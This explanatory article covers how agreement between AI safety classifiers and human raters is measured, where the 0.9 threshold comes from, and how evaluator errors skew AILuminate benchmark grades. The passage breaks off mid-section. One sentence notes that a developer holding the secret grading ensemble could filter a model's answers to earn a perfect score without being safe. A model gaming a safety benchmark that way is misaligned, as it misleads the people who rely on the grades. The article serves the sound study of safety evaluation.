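# Agreement between automated safety classifiers and human raters, and the 0.9 threshold

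## How agreement with human raters is measured

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text as harmful or safe. Some are trained only for this task, while others are general chat models given a prompt, usually called judges. Evaluators use classifiers because there is too much text for people to read. To measure how often an AI model (the target model) gives harmful answers, an evaluator sends it thousands of prompts and has a classifier label the answers. When a developer reports that its model answered harmfully in 2 per cent of cases, the figure is usually based on a classifier's labels.

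The count is only as reliable as the classifier's labels, so evaluators check those labels against human judgment. They have people label a sample of the answers, then assign each answer a single reference label, which may come from one rater, a majority vote, or an adjudicator who rules on disputed cases. Finally, they compare the classifier's labels with the reference labels.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares grades from three language models with a human consensus, using Cohen's kappa (κ), which is explained below. The models used several criteria to grade chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. On single criteria, the vote's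 agreement with people ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral".

Whether a kappa of 0.74 is good depends on what kappa measures, and the researchers could have chosen another statistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model graders in medicine, lists nine statistics in common use. The same classifier, on the same answers, can score 0.98 on one and 0.39 on another.

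### The two-by-two table

If people label 100 of 1,000 answers harmful and the other 900 safe, and a classifier labels the same answers, each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on the label people gave it and the label the classifier gave it.

| | People: harmful | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: harmful | 80 (hits) | 20 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Classifier: safe | 20 (misses) | 880 (correct passes) | 900 |
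| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Statisticians write TP for the hits (true positives), FP for the false alarms, FN for the misses and TN for the correct passes. The simpler measures are all fractions of these counts:

- Raw agreement, the share of answers on which classifier and people give the same label, is (TP + TN) / n, here 960/1,000 = 0.96. Its other name is accuracy, when one takes the human label as the truth.
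- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the harmful answers that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of the safe answers that it passes: TN / (TN + FP) = 880/900 = 0.978.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/100 = 0.80.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160/200 = 0.80.

Recall and precision are equal here only because there are 20 misses and 20 false alarms. Recall is the share of the answers people found harmful that the classifier flagged, while precision is the share of the flagged answers that people found harmful.

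*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the F1 formula leaves out correct passes and that the result depends on which label is called positive. The table above gives an F1 of 0.80 if "harmful" is the positive label and 0.98 if "safe" is. Readers cannot tell which kind of F1 score they are looking at unless the positive label is named.

### Cohen's kappa

A simpler defect of raw agreement is that a classifier can score well without reading the answers. One that labelled all 1,000 answers safe would agree with people on 900 and score 0.90. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, by the statistician Martin Bland, illustrates the problem with invented observers. Observer A answers "no" for 80 subjects out of 100. Observer C answers "no" every time and so agrees with A on 80 per cent of the subjects. Observer D answers "yes" for 20 subjects, chosen with no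 relation to A's answers, and still agrees with A on 68 per cent.

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take such agreement out of the score. The formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the raw agreement and Pe is the agreement that the two raters would reach by chance, if each kept to his or her own frequency of labels but the two rated independently of one another. In the table, people call 10 per cent of the answers harmful, and so does the classifier. By chance both would say "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the answers and both would say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. So Pe is 0.82, and

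κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.14 / 0.18 = 0.78.

Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.82, and the classifier achieves 0.14 of the remaining 0.18. The score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Observers C and D both score 0.

Bland also shows that κ is always lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect. A κ of 0.9 is therefore harder to achieve than a raw agreement of 0.9, often much harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites one dataset on which a judge had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a κ of 0.59.

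Because κ is estimated from a sample, it has a sampling error. Bland gives the standard error as √(Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)). For the table above this is 0.034, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.85. This formula is an approximation. *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen’s Kappa* (He, Baker and colleagues) notes that statisticians have no single agreed way to compute the standard error, and uses simulations instead. When the true κ was 0.6, the estimate was above 0.7 in about 14 per cent of runs with 60 items and about 3 per cent of runs with 200. The simulated raters used the two labels about equally often. The uncertainty is larger when one label is much more common than the other.

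### More raters, graded labels and scores

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, works for any number of raters, whereas Cohen's formula is limited to two. Each answer is scored by the fraction of rater pairs who gave it the same label. If two of three raters say "harmful" and the third disagrees, one of the three pairs agrees, and the answer contributes 1/3. Po is the average over all answers. Pe is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pooled labels of all the raters match. In Bland's example, ten analysts watched recordings of family discussions and classified 40 statements as made in the role of adult, parent or child. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, far too high to be due to chance but well short of consensus. Because it pools the raters' labels, Fleiss' kappa is strictly an extension of an older statistic, Scott's pi, and not of Cohen's kappa.

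Krippendorff's alpha (α) also takes any number of raters, and it can handle missing ratings and ordered labels. It is defined as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if labels had no connection with the items. On an ordered scale, a small disagreement adds less to Do than a large one. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles presented a political candidate, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". They made 159 of a possible 200 judgements. Alpha was 0.76 when the scale was treated as ordered, but 0.48 when the four points were treated as unordered categories, because most of the disagreements were only one step wide and now counted in full. Anyone who grades harm as none, mild or severe must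 also choose whether to treat the labels as ordered. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted measures like this are often better for labelling text, but concede that their values are harder to interpret.

Hayes and Krippendorff also criticize Cohen's kappa, because it can be higher when the raters' disagreements all run in one direction. Suppose the classifier and people agree on 80 answers out of 100, 40 harmful and 40 safe, and the 20 disagreements split evenly into 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Then κ is 0.60. If all 20 are misses instead, κ rises slightly, to 0.62, even though the classifier is now systematically lenient. This happens because the two raters' label frequencies now differ, which lowers Pe. Alpha is 0.60 in both cases.

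When a judge gives a score instead of a label, such as a severity rating from 1 to 5, researchers often report its correlation with the human scores. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how closely they follow the same ranking. Neither measures agreement. If a judge rates every answer exactly one point lower than people do, both correlations are 1, even though the judge never gives the same score as people. If people count 3 and above as harmful, that judge will pass every answer they scored 3. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports Cohen's κ on pass or fail alongside its correlations for this reason. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 met its correlation threshold of 0.80. Only 27 of those reached the top tier on Cohen's κ, which was judged against how well human annotators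 agreed with each other. Correlation is suitable for ranking target models, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers a judge lets through.

### One classifier, three samples

Now suppose the classifier's recall stays at 0.80 and its specificity at 880/900, but an evaluator tests it on samples that differ in prevalence, the share of answers that are harmful.

| | 100 harmful in 1,000 | 450 harmful in 900 | 10 harmful in 1,000 |
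|---|---|---|---|
| Hits / misses | 80 / 20 | 360 / 90 | 8 / 2 |
| False alarms / correct passes | 20 / 880 | 10 / 440 | 22 / 968 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.976 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

Whether this classifier meets a threshold of 0.9, which comes from test theory, depends on the measure and on the share of harmful answers in the sample. Its raw agreement reaches 0.9 when a tenth or a hundredth of the answers are harmful, but not when half are. Its specificity is at least 0.9 in all three samples, while its κ is always below 0.9. Its precision reaches 0.9 only when half the answers are harmful, and when one in a hundred is harmful, about three in four flags are false.

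Raw agreement behaves this way because it is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of harmful and safe answers. When 99 per cent of the answers are safe, the average is almost all specificity, and missing every harmful answer would lower it by only one percentage point. This creates a bad incentive, because the less informative test gets the higher score. An evaluator who collects 450 harmful answers learns a good deal about what the classifier misses, but gets 0.89. Taking answers as they come gives 0.976, but leaves only ten harmful answers for estimating recall, so each one changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

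The two values of κ are equal by coincidence, since the same classifier would have a κ of about 0.81 if a quarter of the answers were harmful. Below a prevalence of 10 per cent, κ falls steeply. With 10 harmful answers in 1,000, people call 1 per cent of the answers harmful and the classifier calls 3 per cent harmful, so Pe is 0.01 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.961. That leaves less than 0.04 for agreement beyond chance, and the 24 errors take away 0.024 of it, so κ = 0.0154/0.0394 = 0.39. Dividing by such a small number also increases the standard error, and by Bland's formula the confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.63. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem, because for two raters and two labels it is almost the same as κ, and here it is also 0.39.

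### The dispute over kappa when harm is rare

Harmful answers are rare in most safety evaluations, so it matters a great deal whether one should believe κ at low prevalence. Bland puts the dependence into a formula. Let each of two observers be right with probability q, whatever the true label, and let p be the share of truly harmful answers. Then

κ = p(1 − p) / [ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p) ].

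κ depends on how common harmful answers are, even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Two raters who are each right 95 per cent of the time get a κ of 0.81 when half the answers are harmful, 0.61 when 10 per cent are, and 0.14 when 1 per cent are. Bland therefore warns that adding extra cases from the rare category to a test sample gives a higher κ than the same raters would get on the population.

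Gwet (2008) argues in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that low kappa despite high agreement is a fault in the statistic. In his example, two raters both rate 118 of 125 subjects "positive" and disagree on the other 7. They agree on 94.4 per cent of subjects, yet Scott's pi is −0.03 and Cohen's κ is also slightly below zero, which would mean they agreed less often than expected by chance. Gwet traces this to Pe, kappa's term for chance agreement, which treats every rating as if it could be random. In his view, chance agreement can arise only when a rater is guessing, and raters who agree this often are probably not guessing much.

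His replacement, AC1, keeps the shape of the formula and changes the chance term:

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of the two raters' shares of positive labels. The reasoning goes in steps. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that somebody guessed. Nobody can observe guesses directly. But raters who guessed on everything would split their labels evenly, so Gwet takes the evenness of the split as a stand-in for the amount of guessing: 4π(1 − π), which is 1 at an even split and approaches 0 as one label disappears. Half of that is 2π(1 − π). On his 125 subjects AC1 comes to 0.94. He also simulated raters who guess on 5 or 20 per cent of the cases, at a prevalence of 95 per cent. Kappa fell between 32 and 60 per cent short of the true reliability, and AC1 never more than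 about 2 per cent short.

The example classifier's AC1 is 0.95 when 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, 0.78 when the sample is evenly split, and 0.975 when 10 of 1,000 are harmful. It would therefore pass or fail a 0.9 threshold on the same samples whether the threshold applied to AC1 or to raw agreement, which is a reason to doubt that AC1 is the more useful measure here.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain that AC1 compares the agreement raters achieved with the disagreement one would expect. If two raters label independently and each says "positive" with frequency π, they disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), which is the value AC1 uses for chance agreement. For a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes rarer, which is when agreement is easiest to reach, whereas κ falls. In their example, two raters each say "positive"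 90 per cent of the time and agree on 80 per cent of the subjects. This is the lowest agreement possible with those frequencies, since the raters never both say "negative" for the same subject, yet AC1 is 0.76 while κ is −0.11. They respond to the simulation by arguing that Gwet defined the "true" reliability within the same model of guessing from which he derived AC1, so it is unsurprising that AC1 comes closest to it.

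This objection seems decisive for safety classifiers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 10 of them harmful, a classifier that labels everything safe has an AC1 of 0.99, while the working classifier, which finds 8 of the 10, has an AC1 of 0.975. Because AC1 ranks the useless classifier above the working one, it cannot be used to certify either. Kappa ranks them in the right order, with 0 for the useless classifier and 0.39 for the working one.

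If "positive" in Gwet's table is read as "safe", one rater flagged 2 answers as harmful and the other flagged 5, with no answer flagged by both. If the question is whether they can recognise harm, a κ near zero is about right. Vach and Gerke argue that kappa's problems "have been exaggerated", and that any sensible measure has to depend on prevalence to some extent. Still, Gwet is right that a κ of 0.39 is easy to misread. It does not mean that the classifier became worse at spotting harm, and it is not comparable with a κ of 0.78 from a sample with a different prevalence. For the same reason, Vach and Gerke object to interpreting AC1 with the verbal scales that statisticians drew up for kappa, on which anything above 0.8 counts as "almost perfect".

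*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings instead of as a single number. In the example with 10 harmful answers in 1,000, agreement is 0.40 on "harmful", which is the same as the F1 score, and 0.99 on "safe". Readers can then see that agreement is low on the harmful ratings.

Kappa and related statistics measure how consistent two raters are when neither has special authority. Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue that if the human label counts as the truth, correcting for chance is irrelevant, and the classifier should be judged by how well it separates harmful content from safe content. Human raters disagree among themselves, so treating their label as the truth is open to question. Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, which is recall + specificity − 1, or balanced accuracy, which is the average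 of recall and specificity. For the classifier in the example, J is 0.78 and balanced accuracy is 0.89 in all three samples.

J also has a direct meaning for anyone who compares target models. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is x, the classifier will report

y = recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x),

and so it shrinks the difference between two models by the factor J. Two models with true rates of 1 and 5 per cent come out at 3.0 and 6.1 per cent. The order survives, the gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.1, and the safer model's rate is three times too high.

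The choice of measure can change which classifier an evaluator adopts. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3 per cent of them violations. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while judge B has a recall of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, and also on κ when it is calculated from the paper's counts (0.42 against 0.38). A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is true for comparing target models. But A also raises 133 false alarms to B's 69, and someone who has to read every flagged answer might reasonably prefer B. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, and whether that is appropriate depends on how much each kind of error matters to the evaluator, which no formula can determine.

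Recall stays at 0.80 across samples only if the harmful answers in each are equally hard to recognise. An evaluator who fills the harmful half of a test set with blatant cases will measure a higher recall than the classifier has on subtle ones.

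## Nunnally's rule and the origin of the 0.9 threshold

The 0.9 threshold predates language models and comes from psychological testing. Jum Nunnally, an American psychologist, recommended it in the 1978 edition of his textbook *Psychometric Theory*. He was writing about the reliability of test scores, which is the extent to which people would get the same scores if they retook a test under the same conditions. He was not writing about whether two raters give a text the same label.

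*The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reprints Nunnally's passage on reliability. Nunnally says that how reliable a test must be depends on its use. In the early stages of research, a rough instrument saves time and energy, and 0.70 is enough. In basic research that compares group averages or looks for correlations, 0.80 is adequate. When important decisions depend on one person's exact score, he finds it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted", and sets 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

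Later researchers mostly remembered the lowest of these numbers. Lance and colleagues searched the 2000 to 2004 issues of 11 journals and found 90 citations of Nunnally's book, 40 of them for a cut-off of 0.70. Only 4 of the 40 concerned early research or the development of a new scale, where Nunnally thought 0.70 was enough. Another 26 used the cut-off to justify basic or applied research, for which he had asked for at least 0.80.

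The 0.9 cut-off for model fit has a similar history. In 1980 Bentler and Bonett, who worked on statistical models of survey data, remarked that models scoring below 0.9 on certain indices of fit "can usually be improved substantially". They did not say that models scoring above 0.9 fit well. Lance and colleagues examined 32 later articles that used this cut-off and cited Bentler and Bonett, and found that 22 credited them with that claim and only 2 reported their remark accurately. Citing Nunnally as saying that 0.90 is good would be just as wrong, since he called it the least one should accept.

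### Why Nunnally asked for 0.90

Nunnally's reason was the size of the error in a single score. In classical test theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average that the person would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. Because the errors are random, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores, which Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, write as

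reliability = 1 − (error variance / observed variance).

Solving for the error and taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability).

At a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is √0.10, or about 0.32, of a standard deviation, which is the "almost one-third" that Nunnally mentions. Because of the square root, the error shrinks slowly as reliability rises, and halving it would take a reliability of 0.975.

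Suppose scores on a licensing examination have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a candidate's true score is 5 points above the pass mark. If errors follow a normal distribution, the candidate's chance of failing is as follows.

| Reliability | Standard error, in standard deviations | Standard error, in points | Chance that the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 8.2 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 6.7 | 23% |
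| 0.90 | 0.32 | 4.7 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 3.4 | 7% |

Even at Nunnally's minimum of 0.9, about one such candidate in seven fails an examination they should pass, which helps explain why he preferred 0.95.

The same errors matter much less in basic research. With a reliability of 0.80, the standard error of one person's score is 0.45 of a standard deviation, but for the average of 100 people it is only 0.045, because random errors largely cancel out. Measurement error affects correlations more, but it lowers them predictably, so researchers can accept the reduction or correct for it. The expected correlation between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as 0.40.

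Sijtsma and van der Ark nevertheless call it "misguided" to advise that a test measures individuals precisely once its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90, and they cite a later edition of Nunnally's textbook as an example. They point out that reliability is a property of a group of scores, and that researchers who want to know how precise one person's score is should look at the standard error. The licensing examination, for instance, has a standard error of 4.7 points when its reliability is 0.90 and the standard deviation of its scores is 15 points. If a more uniform group takes it, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error stays the same, the reliability drops to about 0.78. The examination then fails Nunnally's standard, although it measures each candidate as precisely as before.

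This objection seems right, though it applies less to Nunnally than to people who quote his number without his argument, since he based 0.90 on the standard error. A similar objection applies to κ, which falls when harmful answers are rare even if the classifier's error rates don't change. For a classifier, the counterparts of the standard error are two error rates, the share of harmful answers it misses and the share of safe answers it flags. An evaluator who knows both can work out what they mean for a given use, which nobody can do from a single coefficient.

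### The cut-offs for agreement

The best-known cut-offs among researchers who label texts come from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the α coefficient for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other messages. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as writing in 2004 that it is customary to require an α of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable.

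The reason for 0.8 goes back to 1980, when, according to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Krippendorff observed that correlations computed from hand-coded data with a reliability below 0.8 "tend to be insignificant". His observation describes the practice of one field, and computing correlations has little to do with counting harmful answers. Whether a correlation is significant also depends on the sample size. Reidsma and Carletta report no comparable argument for 0.667. Krippendorff also did not treat 0.800 as the only possible requirement. A table of sample sizes based on his work, in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-coding software, offers 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as alternative minimums. With four equally common codes, two coders need 139 codings to show that α is at least 0.800 at the 5 per cent significance level.

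The usual reference for κ is a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. They attached a word to each fifth of the range from 0 to 1 and called anything below 0 "poor". They had no argument for the boundaries. According to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, which applies the scale to a questionnaire for child-care centres, Landis and Koch state clearly that the guidelines are arbitrary.

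*Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012) gives a stricter scale. Some boundaries of the two scales differ by 0.01, which the table does not show.

| κ | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

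Gemini's agreement with the human consensus on replies to users with signs of psychosis (κ = 0.75) is "substantial" on one scale and "moderate" on the other. Under Krippendorff's standard for α, a value of that size would support only tentative conclusions.

According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of “Sysmex UN2000 detection of protein/creatinine ratio …”*, a statistical commentary on a laboratory study, McHugh argued that calling 61 per cent agreement "substantial" could mislead a clinical laboratory, where an error rate of 40 per cent would be serious. In this form, the argument confuses κ with raw agreement. If two raters each call half of the items positive, a κ of 0.61 means that they disagree on about 20 per cent of them. If each calls a tenth positive, they disagree on about 7 per cent at the same κ. McHugh is right that the standard should be higher when the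 stakes are high, but this argument doesn't show that the threshold should be 0.80 or 0.90.

The closest thing to a 0.9 rule for agreement comes from Kimberly Neuendorf's 2002 handbook of content analysis. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, report that she reviewed several methodologists' rules of thumb and concluded that coefficients of 0.90 or more "would be acceptable to all". She found that 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations, and that methodologists disagreed greatly about anything lower. Neuendorf therefore based 0.90 on consensus among methodologists, whereas Nunnally tried to derive his threshold from the harm that the remaining errors might do.

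### Why 0.9 means different things on different scales

Neuendorf's summary covers coefficients in general, but Lombard and colleagues think the cut-off should depend on the coefficient. They recommend a higher cut-off for raw agreement and allow a lower one for κ and α. When they coded 200 articles for their own study, they accepted a variable as reliable if α was at least 0.70 or, failing that, if raw agreement was at least 0.90.

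The gap between raw agreement and κ can be much wider. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a test in which eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. Raw agreement was between 90 and 100 per cent on every item, so every item would meet a threshold of 0.9. Fleiss' κ, however, ranged from −0.006 to 1.000. On one item, κ was only 0.027 despite 97 per cent agreement, because nearly all the ratings were the same. On five items, all the ratings were identical, so κ could not be calculated.

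For a safety classifier, the difference between raw agreement and κ matters most in how many harmful answers the classifier can miss. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing has a raw agreement of 0.90. A classifier that flags 100 answers can make only 18 errors, 9 misses and 9 false alarms, to reach a κ of 0.90, and its raw agreement is then 0.982. A reader who sees "0.9 agreement with humans" in a report can't tell these two classifiers apart without knowing which measure was used.

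Nunnally's 0.90 is on yet another scale. Reliability in his sense is the correlation between two equivalent versions of a test, and Sijtsma and van der Ark show that it equals the square of the correlation between observed scores and true scores. The scores on a test with a reliability of 0.90 therefore have a correlation of about 0.95 with the true scores. If a judge's ratings of the severity of answers had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings, the human ratings counted as the true scores, and the judge's errors were random, the judge's reliability would be 0.90 squared, or 0.81. That is below Nunnally's minimum for important decisions.

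Some reliability coefficients, like correlations, are entirely insensitive to disagreement. Hayes and Krippendorff explain that these include Cronbach's alpha, the coefficient researchers most often report for questionnaires, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Lance and colleagues note that Nunnally did not tie his standards to any particular coefficient.

### A convention, and what it takes for granted

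For safety classifiers, 0.9 is a convention borrowed from a textbook on psychological tests or a survey of rules of thumb in content analysis. Neither is a technical standard for AI evaluation, and Lombard and colleagues wrote in 2002 that even content analysis had "no established standards" for an acceptable level. Agreeing on the threshold in advance is still useful because it stops evaluators from choosing one after they have seen their results. But evaluators who adopt 0.9 have to say which measure it applies to and justify it for their use.

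Evaluators can measure higher agreement on a sample than they would find on all the answers. To estimate this uncertainty, Hayes and Krippendorff draw thousands of new samples from their own data and recalculate α each time. In their newspaper example, the α of 0.76 had a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 1 per cent chance of being below 0.70 and a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.80. A classifier that scores exactly 0.90 on a sample has therefore not shown that it meets a minimum of 0.90. By Bland's formula for the standard error, κ would have to be about 0.94 in a sample of 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, for the whole 95 per cent interval to lie above 0.90.

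Nunnally's stricter standard is the natural one for a classifier that decides whether to block a particular answer, because its errors affect individual cases, as an examiner's do. An evaluator who only measures how often a target model gives harmful answers might justify using his more lenient standard for research by arguing that errors cancel out over thousands of answers.

That claim is wrong, because the errors cancel out only if they are random. If a classifier reports a rate of 3 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent, as in the earlier example, collecting more answers only makes the wrong figure more precise. Krippendorff likewise required disagreement to be random for his 0.8 threshold, and he advised analysts to look for patterns in it.

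To test how coders' errors affect a classifier, Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, introduced errors such as human coders might make, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the coders' errors were random, the network was more accurate than it appeared to be, since some of its supposed mistakes were the coders' own. When the coders overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and these errors were scored as correct because they matched the coders' labels. If the features only weakly predicted the correct label, the measured accuracy could be too high even when the coders' κ was above 0.8. Developers who train a safety classifier on people's labels and then validate it against labels from the same people risk overestimating its accuracy in this way, whatever threshold they set.

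Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This can't work when the only labels are "harmful" and "safe", because the two labels on every disputed item must be opposites. Evaluators can instead compare the number of misses with the number of false alarms separately for each kind of harm.

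## The AILuminate benchmark: why rare harms demand an accurate classifier

How accurate a safety classifier has to be depends on how people use its labels. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, publishes the AILuminate benchmark, which uses such labels to give chat models public grades. The grades are meant to help people decide whether to release, buy or permit a system.

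*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark. The official test sends a model 12,000 English prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Five hazards are physical, such as violent crimes and suicide, five are nonphysical, such as defamation and hate, and two, sexual content and specialized advice, are harmful only in some settings. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse. None imitates an expert attacker. Developers can practise on a separate set of 12,000 prompts, but the official set is secret so that they can't train on it.

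An answer violates the standard if it breaks a written policy. For instance, an answer may describe a violent crime but may not encourage or enable one. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, raters check whether the answer contains advice and a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct, so wrong medical advice with a disclaimer normally passes. Agreement between a classifier and human raters therefore means that both gave the same verdict under this policy.

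### The evaluator and its errors

MLCommons labels the answers with an ensemble, a group of models whose verdicts it combines into one. Some are safety classifiers tuned for the benchmark, and others are general language models given a prompt. MLCommons uses several because a single model might be biased towards models from its own developer. It doesn't disclose the models or the rule for combining them, because a developer who had the ensemble could use it to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score without perfect safety. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the ensemble's errors.

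Two contractors supplied the human labels. Three raters labelled each sampled answer, and MLCommons tuned its classifiers on the majority label. People also label a small share of the benchmark's answers to check the ensemble. Each classifier has an adjustable threshold, based on how evenly it divides its probability between "safe" and "unsafe". Adjusting the threshold to reduce misses produces more false alarms. MLCommons prioritised avoiding misses and getting repeatable results. Ghosh and colleagues explain that most of the models they test usually answer safely, so the evaluator has to catch the rare violations.

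They write that the consequence is a "high false-unsafe rate", meaning many false alarms, but their text gives no figure for either kind of error. In the paper's appendix, a checklist of ways a benchmark can fail, they write that the evaluator reliably achieves a low rate of false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the main text. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the accuracy only as "acceptable".

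A model's score is the percentage of its answers that the evaluator labels as violating. MLCommons converts this score into one of five grades, four of which depend on how it compares with a reference system's score.

| Grade | Share of answers labelled violating |
|---|---|
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
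| Very Good | at most half the reference |
| Excellent | at most 0.1 per cent |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and using the worse of their two scores. The grades are therefore relative to what small, freely available models achieve.

Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, the randomness of a model's answers, and the evaluator's mistakes, which they think are the largest source. When they calculate upper and lower bounds from the evaluator's two error rates, the range for one model can cover several grades. They argue, however, that the evaluator makes the same mistakes on the reference system, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good result shows only that the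 test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

### What the evaluator's errors do to a ratio

The argument that the errors affect both systems equally is only half right. In the earlier formula for the observed rate y, where x is the true share of harmful answers, the first term stands for the harmful answers that the classifier flags and the second for its false alarms:

y = x × recall + (1 − x) × (1 − specificity).

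The next table applies this to a reference system with a true rate of 1 per cent and a model with a true rate of 3 per cent. The error rates are illustrative, not AILuminate's.

| Recall | Specificity | Reference (true rate 1%) | Model (true rate 3%) | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.8% | 12.4% | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10.9% | 12.7% | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 1.94 |
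| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.80 |

When a classifier's recall and specificity are both 0.9, a system that gives three times as many harmful answers as the reference system gets only 1.15 times as many flags. The reference system gives 99 safe answers for every harmful one, and the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of the safe answers, so nearly all the flags are false alarms. Raising specificity restores most of the threefold difference, while raising recall barely helps.

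Misses cancel out in a ratio. If a classifier misses a tenth of the harmful answers from both systems and raises no false alarms, both measured rates fall by a tenth and their ratio stays the same. False alarms add roughly the same amount to both rates, so they mostly cancel out in the difference between the rates but not in the ratio. AILuminate bases its grades on the ratio, so false alarms distort them, but MLCommons tuned its evaluator to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

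The model in the first row of the table should be graded Poor but would be graded Good. It would need an observed rate of 32.4 per cent to be graded Poor, which corresponds to a true rate of 28 per cent. A model that never gave a harmful answer would have an observed rate of 10 per cent and would also be graded Good.

The top grade, Excellent, requires an even more accurate evaluator. A model with no harmful answers can earn it only if the evaluator flags at most 12 of its 12,000 answers, which takes a specificity of 0.999. At 0.99, the evaluator would flag about 120. No model had been graded Excellent on version 1.0 when MLCommons published its later jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. That may be because none was safe enough, but an evaluator with many false alarms would have produced the same result.

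### Correcting the observed rate

If the error rates are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the solution in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges:

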